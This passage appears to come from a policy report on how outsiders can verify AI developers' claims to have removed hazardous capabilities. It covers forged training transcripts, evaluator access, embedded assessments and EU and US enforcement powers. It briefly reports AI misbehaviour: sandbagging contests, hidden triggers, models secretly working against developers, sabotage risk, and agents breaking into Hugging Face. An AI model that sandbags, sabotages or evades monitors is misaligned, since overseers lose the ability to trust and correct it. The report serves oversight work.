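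A developer with a complete training transcript could therefore replace every batch that contained the data it claims to have unlearned. The edited transcript would pass a re-run even though the developer never changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that a developer can credibly claim only to have followed a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can audit it.

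It is unclear how well forging would hide a whole subject in a large language model's training data. The experiment hid one image at a time among very similar ones. A batch of cookery pages is unlikely to change a model in the same way as a batch of virology papers, and replacements that did might teach it much the same virology. Choi and colleagues also argue that their fixed data order blocks forged transcripts, since replacing one document reshuffles all the others. Thudi and colleagues accept that a scheme that resists the known attacks might satisfy an auditor, but they expect an arms race between better forgeries and better checks. They add that proving each calculation would not be enough, because a developer could first find the forged batches and then actually train on them. They think auditors may also need rules about where the data came from.

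The argument concerns a model's history and doesn't undermine direct tests of its abilities. If the same weights could have come from either dataset, the model can do the same things in both cases, and a recovery test will give the same result. Deeb and Roger's test with held-back facts also still works, because it measures whether the weights contain the information, however it got there. Whether the information is there is usually the more important question for someone who wants to know if a model can help make a weapon. Thudi and colleagues' result matters more to a person who asks a company to delete a record, or to a regulator checking whether a developer carried out the unlearning it described.

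### Re-running the unlearning itself

The regulator in that last case has the advantage that unlearning usually takes far fewer steps than pretraining. A verifier with the pre-removal checkpoint, the forget set and the code could repeat the whole unlearning run and check that the result matches the released weights, apart from rounding differences. Like a recovery test, the re-run can take place in a clean room, with commitments to confirm that the files are the originals.

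Scher and Thiergart list partially re-running the work done on the chips as one way to check unlearning. They rate the feasibility of unlearning as "Medium", with a timescale of one to five years, and write that current techniques are insufficient. That rating also covers whether unlearning works, so it does not show how difficult the re-running would be. Re-running is probably the easier part when a regulator can enter a single company's building. Rival governments would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

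A successful re-run shows only that the developer followed the procedure, not that the procedure removed any hazardous capabilities. A verifier could repeat every stage of the system designed by Tiwary and colleagues and get a perfect audit score while the original model still drafted the answers.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

The last step is to confirm that the model people use is the same file that evaluators tested. With an open-weight model, anyone can do this by fingerprinting the downloaded weights and comparing the result with the fingerprint in the evaluator's report, since any difference between the files changes the fingerprint.

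Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. The developer could run its public service inside enclaves that sign a fingerprint of the weights they load, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using this method to compare the weights used in evaluation and deployment. The developer could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, but Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes nearly 15 minutes. They also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which comes from a blog post without peer review. Methods that need less computation check for a model's characteristic patterns of internal activity, but they give only statistical evidence.

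Developers may serve compressed versions of a model to save money, and each version has a different exact fingerprint. The developer should therefore commit to every version it serves. An evaluator who has tested the full version can compress it with the developer's program and check that the fingerprints match. The evaluator should still repeat some tests on the compressed version, because compression can change the scores.

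If the evaluators tested an earlier snapshot, as the outside biology experts did with Opus 4.7, a fingerprint will confirm that it differs from the released model but not whether the difference affects the hazardous capability. The developer can provide the record of the training between the two, or the evaluators can repeat their most important tests on the released weights.

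## Outside reviewers working by the developer's consent

Recovery tests on closed models, comparisons with earlier checkpoints, clean rooms and training records all require access that only the developer can give. Unless a law compels it to give that access, the developer decides who gets it and on what terms. OpenAI says it has let outside evaluators test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and other companies have made similar arrangements.

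### What a developer can grant

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of an evaluator's access: what the evaluator may do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

Black-box access, their lowest level of model access before release, lets an evaluator send questions and read answers. The developer may also provide a helpful-only version, switch off the blocking software, show the model's raw reasoning, or supply checkpoints from different points in training. A developer could therefore let an evaluator question a pre-removal checkpoint without revealing the model's internals. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each token. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change the model's internal activity and design new kinds of training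 for it.

For information, Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. What they list under training data matters most for a removal claim.

| Disclosure | What the evaluator learns about the training data |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Which topics and websites the developer excluded, and which dual-use topics (useful for both harmless and harmful purposes) it kept |
| Substantial | What share of the data is dual-use, and an estimate of how much dual-use material got past the filters |
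| Comprehensive | How the developer chose and filtered its data and made its synthetic data, with controlled searches of the datasets |

Someone inspecting the filter would most want the estimate in the middle row, but it comes from the developer. Evaluators can check it only if they can search the data.

Charnock and colleagues combine the two scales into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. An evaluator at AL2 could try to restore a removed capability, but would need AL3 to check whether the filter worked as the developer says. More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator who has the whole dataset but can only send prompts will find it very hard to detect a hidden trigger in the model.

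The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Rushing weakens most evaluations, but when the evaluators are checking a removal claim it also favours the developer, because weak elicitation produces the low score the developer hopes for. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest, the evaluators misjudged most of the models even with 160 working hours.

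Longer access also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, and the evaluators' findings may then apply to a version that nobody uses. OpenAI dealt with this for its o3 model by giving outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, as it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveyed AI companies about their safety practices.

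### What the government institutes receive

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also work by agreement with the companies. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described what the institutes had done with their access. Whittaker summarises the two accounts for a British law firm in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The companies had provided models, documentation, internal tools and details of their safeguards. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, AISI received helpful-only variants and could read the reasoning of the program that monitors for biological misuse.

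AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with older hacking techniques into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

None of the work in Whittaker's summary tested whether a model lacked a capability, though the helpful-only variants would be suitable for such a test. The summary also does not mention any access to training data or filters, which an institute would need in order to check how a developer had removed a capability.

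### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

In October 2025, METR published an account of its review of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. METR was unusually open about the terms on which it worked.

OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of its fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on the fine-tuned model. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice.

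OpenAI also set the scope, which covered only recommendations that would improve elicitation or add a test, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
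|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR's figures add up to 8, while OpenAI says in the model card that it adopted 9. The difference may come from a request for clear thresholds, which METR counted as only partly met.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten human experts on the other three biology tests, so METR thought ProtocolQA might determine whether OpenAI classed a model as "High" risk. At METR's urging, OpenAI ran further checks on the test. It corrected faults that had made scores too high, reran all the models, and added similar exercises to the fine-tuning data. METR also asked OpenAI to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability, and OpenAI published results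 for a version of gpt-oss that it had trained only to stop refusing. An outsider checking a removal claim would also need to distinguish refusals from a lack of ability.

METR considered its urgent request for clear "High" classification criteria only partly met. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had written down before the tests. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or the procedure it had followed. METR suggested that a developer could at least show its thresholds to outside reviewers before each evaluation. Otherwise, a reviewer cannot tell whether the developer decided what counts as a low enough score before or after seeing the result.

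METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit. It had pointed to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft when discussing OpenAI's response on the thresholds. OpenAI regards unpublished drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. The deleted passage concerned the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met, and readers know about the deletion only because METR mentioned it in a footnote.

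METR's review covered the fine-tuning tests but not the data filter. METR was not assessing OpenAI's claim that it removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data, and the materials METR lists don't include the filter, the documents it dropped, or an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Someone who reads in the model card that outside experts reviewed the safety tests could easily assume that the experts also checked the removal.

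METR has since had more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. They also approved which of that information METR could disclose. Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work and gave METR the full text. METR (2026) then publicly assessed what Anthropic had redacted and whether its reasons were good.

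The same arrangement would work for a report on a data filter. The developer could black out the list of terms and the examples of hazardous documents, which are dangerous to publish, and a reviewer who had read the full report could say whether the public version represented it fairly.

### What a full audit would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such reviews become a profession like financial auditing. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security ...", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes and staff interviews. A removal claim is a safety claim, so it would fall within an audit's scope.

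They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and speak mainly about one system. This is the best that current practice achieves, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
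- At AAL-3, auditors take fewer of the company's statements for granted and examine more of its systems and processes.
- At AAL-4, they can rule out any deception by the company that would change their conclusions.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The assurance level a removal claim needs depends on which part the auditor is checking. An auditor who can fine-tune the released model can test whether a capability comes back with little reliance on the developer's word, so AAL-1 could be enough for that part. Checking that the developer ran the filter it describes requires the code, the data and conversations with the people who built it, which is closer to AAL-2. Ruling out a second, undeclared set of training documents means ruling out deliberate deception, which takes AAL-4. Researchers have tried the technical methods for this only on models far smaller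 than commercial ones. A public statement such as "we filtered out the dangerous biology" covers all of these parts, so no auditor can yet vouch for the whole statement if the developer is willing to lie.

Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the non-profit research lab Transluce, all of which would probably carry out such audits. Some of them therefore have a stake in the idea, though they also call for a body to audit the auditors and for accreditation that it could withdraw.

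### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators working on its premises (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to doing this whatever other companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

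OpenAI then published its own principles for outside assessors. One is that companies should have time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is reasonable for a flaw in a safeguard, which an attacker could exploit. But if a removal claim is false, the public might not find out until the developer has changed the model or reworded the claim.

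On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord's wording on auditors, "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and adds that nobody had settled who would fund these evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to.

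### What the companies have done since

Anthropic acted first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Whether METR could inspect a data filter would depend on what those teams can see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some material, such as information about training, is too commercially sensitive to publish, so the company lets evaluators see it and report their conclusions.

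OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Reviewer and developer | Subject | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
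| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Apollo, though OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Transluce, with redactions and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

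METR's work at OpenAI concerns misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and the monitoring meant to catch it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these subjects is a removal claim. SecureBio's comes closest, since a developer would describe what a model can't do, and why, in a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. But SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

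Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI shows how an outside evaluator could check a removal claim. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. One of the four claims Apollo is to test at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. For this test, OpenAI will provide training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes it made during training, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). An evaluator could use nearly the same materials to test a claim that training did not teach a model to write exploits.

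### Who pays

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has another reason to keep Anthropic happy, because the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

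Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. This removes the most obvious pressure on the evaluator, but the evaluator must then find other funding for the staff needed to run a recovery test or apply a classifier to billions of documents.

Reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to developers. Gyges, who thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. But few people outside the companies know enough to test a frontier model, so a rule that strict might leave nobody qualified to check a removal claim.

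Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. They also want the field to look urgently for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Who sets the scope

In all of these arrangements, the developer makes the final decision on access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff, approved beforehand by OpenAI, will spend six weeks on site with a few models and some of OpenAI's tests. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

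METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the assessment's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but OpenAI acknowledges the narrower scope in its announcement.

The restrictions on talking to staff could matter a great deal for a removal claim, because the engineers who built a filter would know which datasets skipped it. OpenAI pre-approves the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR story, reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of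 the research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside reviewers. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

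Time also limits what reviewers can examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as much worse than a human researcher's. The training corpus behind a removal claim would be far larger than the material they reviewed.

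### Who may publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations say that on October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

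A developer could misuse even a narrow right to redact, because the facts that would settle a removal claim are often ones it has good reason to keep secret. For example, the number of hazardous documents that got past a filter reveals something about the size and make-up of the corpus. Apollo's terms with OpenAI offer some protection, since OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

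Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the filter had skipped a batch of licensed journals, Apollo would need to find the journals in the data or get OpenAI's confirmation. Without either, Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

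Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Auditors checking a removal claim could similarly give the hazardous details to the committee or a regulator and publish the verdict.

### Who may walk away

Gyges's main objection to Anthropic's plan is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Either side can end a voluntary arrangement, but a developer that withdraws loses some credibility, while a reviewer that resigns loses its access and probably remains bound by its confidentiality agreement. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from including confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. A reviewer that left because the company refused to show it the filter might not be free to say so. Transluce avoids part of this problem by agreeing in advance that it will publish the requests OpenAI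 declined.

The developer can also choose a more agreeable reviewer next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms for all audits to prevent this.

An even easier option for a developer with a weak removal claim is to invite reviewers to examine something else. OpenAI chose alignment, safeguards and monitoring for its first round, which are reasonable things to examine after the Hugging Face attack. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. If assessments like these are enough to meet those commitments, a company could honour the accord without letting anyone look at its training data.

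## Legal powers to compel access

Developers who invite reviewers decide what the reviewers may see, unless a law gives someone the power to demand the right material. To check a removal claim, a regulator would want the filter and the training data, an earlier or unfiltered version of the model, and permission to train the released model further. Of the laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the most power to demand these, though a developer could dispute some of the demands.

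### Whom the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

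The companies' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. EUbusiness adds that companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, three days after the duties began, so it does not get this extra time.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties.

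The AI Act has no general rule against false public statements about a model, so the Commission has to connect its doubts about a removal claim to one of these duties. This is easy if the developer relies on its filter to reduce the risk of biological weapons. For a smaller model without systemic risk, the Commission could do little more than check whether the developer has documented its data correctly.

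### Requests for documents and information

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires the provider to keep, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The Commission needs no evidence of wrongdoing, but its request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also prompt a request.

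The documentation covers much of what an outsider would want to know first. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists the training process, the testing process and the evaluation results. Annex XI of the Act also requires a description of how the data was curated, with filtering given as an example. A developer that filtered its data should therefore have a description on file, though it might be as short as the one sentence in OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss.

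The Commission could then use its right to additional information to ask for the filter's cut-off score, its error rates and a log of what it removed. The Commission's power to demand the training data itself is less clear. A developer might argue that several hundred terabytes of text are not "information", or that a sample would be enough.

A developer that exaggerates in a blog post breaks no rule in Article 91, but if it repeats the exaggeration in its answer to a Commission request, it risks a fine for supplying incorrect or misleading information. This applies even if its lawyers wrote the answer. The Commission could therefore gain a lot by asking the developer in writing, as separate questions, whether the filter ran, on which datasets, what it achieved, and which released versions the answer covers.

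### The public summary of training data

Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's (2025) template for this summary has fields for general information about the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model" and for the name of any earlier model that the provider modified. The name could matter if a developer filtered its own data but started from somebody else's unfiltered model.

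The public summary of training content describes the data left after filtering, so a reader cannot learn from it what the filter removed. The template calls for a general description of how the provider removed illegal content, but most papers on dangerous viruses are legal to publish, so a developer can answer fully without mentioning them. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the European Commission says the summary is meant for people with legitimate interests, chiefly copyright holders. A safety inspector could use it to find sources to examine more closely, such as a large collection of scientific journals.

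### Access to the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this if the information it received under Article 91 was not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. For this purpose the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is the interface through which other programs use a model.)

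The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026, sets out the procedure and lists what the Commission may request: API access, internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access can match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The provider may not impose technical limits that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not spoil the tests.

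The list does not mention training data, filters, earlier checkpoints or fine-tuning. The Commission might still be able to obtain some of this material, depending on how broadly a court would read the items that are listed.

Access for fine-tuning is the easiest to compel. An evaluator who has the weights and enough computing power can train the model further, and a provider that handed over the weights but forbade training would probably be impeding the evaluation. The filter's code is source code, although a provider could reply that it belongs to the data pipeline, not the model. Access to a pre-removal checkpoint is harder to compel. The Commission may demand "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that the evaluation needs, but a developer could say that the checkpoint is a different model. If the developer's own engineers can open the checkpoint, however, the Commission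 could ask for the same access.

The case for demanding the training data under Article 92 is the weakest. Article 74, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or policing, expressly gives authorities access to training, validation and testing datasets. A developer's lawyers would point out that Article 92 does not. The Commission could reply that employee-level access has no exception for training data. No court has settled the question.

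The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what evaluators do with the model. The evaluators could then ask hazardous questions without leaving a copy for the developer to train on. They would still have to trust that the developer had stopped logging, unless they ran the tests in a secure enclave.

The Commission can hire outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share staff, ownership or resources with any provider, and any contracts with one going back at least 12 months. This rule is sensible, but many of the people with the most experience testing frontier models work for organisations that have arrangements with Anthropic or OpenAI. The regulation does not bar them automatically. The provider can object to an expert, and may well do so if the expert has worked with a competitor.

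### Fines and orders

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission requested. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that tested its filter with the best methods available at the time and reported the result honestly should escape a fine if someone later recovers the capability. A developer that never ran a recovery test would find it harder to argue that it wasn't negligent, now that researchers have shown how quickly unlearned knowledge returns.

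Proof that a claim was false may arrive years later, so the time limits on enforcement matter. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete or misleading information.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to bring its documentation into compliance, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers its own remedy, the Commission can make the offer binding. For example, a developer with a doubtful removal claim could commit to running an agreed recovery test on every new version. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off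 the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement and of a risk of serious damage. For an open-weight model, the Commission would have to act before release.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories.

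In the code's safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified external evaluators test models with systemic risk. There are exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. Evaluation teams should receive the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, information including relevant training data. The wording of the voluntary code therefore gives evaluators a clearer claim to training data than Article 92 gives the Commission, but the developer chooses the evaluator and initially decides what is appropriate to share.

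The code also lists filtering training data among the measures a developer can take to reduce risk. This helps bring removal claims under the Commission's oversight, because a signatory that relies on its filter must explain that reliance to the AI Office. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission has asked for so far

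In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

It first used those powers in the last week of August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, a Saturday. Mätzler is probably better placed to know, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

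According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models had received questions. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab48 reports that some of the recipients were Chinese, so the Commission is at least trying to use its powers on developers abroad.

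In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these accounts mentions an evaluation under Article 92 or a question about data filtering or unlearning. The questions on external evaluations come closest, because a developer that had asked outsiders to check a removal claim would have had to mention it in its answer.

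### Inspections and interviews

A second set of European powers covers products that companies build on their own models, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. It also covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Legislators added these powers to the Act in July 2026, in Articles 75a to 75d.

Under Article 75a, the AI Office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people about the subject of the investigation. Article 92 gives it no comparable powers. Interviews with the engineers could be more useful for checking a removal claim than access to the model. But an Article 75a investigation has to concern the rules for AI systems, and a removal claim is usually about the model. A company could object that the AI Office was using an inspection of its chatbot to investigate the underlying model.

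The Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases on October 12, 2026, and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft rules cover access to evidence, business secrets and time limits.

### The United States

American law currently relies on developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency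 Services.

California's SB 53 gives no state agency the right to test a model or inspect its data. But unlike the AI Act, it directly prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in making biological weapons, so falsely claiming to have removed that ability could break the law as soon as the developer published the claim. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. To prove a case, the attorney general could use ordinary subpoenas or sue and demand evidence. The news organisations did the latter in their copyright suits, and it took them about a year to get useful searches of OpenAI's data.

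New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers much the same companies. It sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it depends on the developer's own documents.

Illinois's SB 315 would require annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditor's task is to confirm that the developer follows its own safety framework, the audit would cover a filter only if the framework relied on it. A developer could then avoid an audit of its filter by announcing it in a blog post and leaving it out of the framework.

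Two California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a channel for complaints about them. Neither bill would have forced a developer to open its training data, although a developer seeking certification might have chosen to.

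The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from companies it suspects of deceptive practices. Those documents could include a filter's code, error rates and removal logs. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a developer's claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. That is easier when a company advertises a "safe" model to schools than when the claim is a sentence deep in a system card. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. These orders can be severe, as in 2021, when the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition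 models it had built from users' photos.

A federal bill, not yet enacted, would go further than any of these laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could ask for the code, the training data, the weights and details of the training. A developer that released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

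### The United Kingdom and China

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and has no legal power to demand access to them. The British data protection regulator can compel a company to hand over information and open its systems for inspection, but only to check how the company handles personal data. It might examine a filter that removes names and addresses, but it would have no reason to examine one that removes virology.

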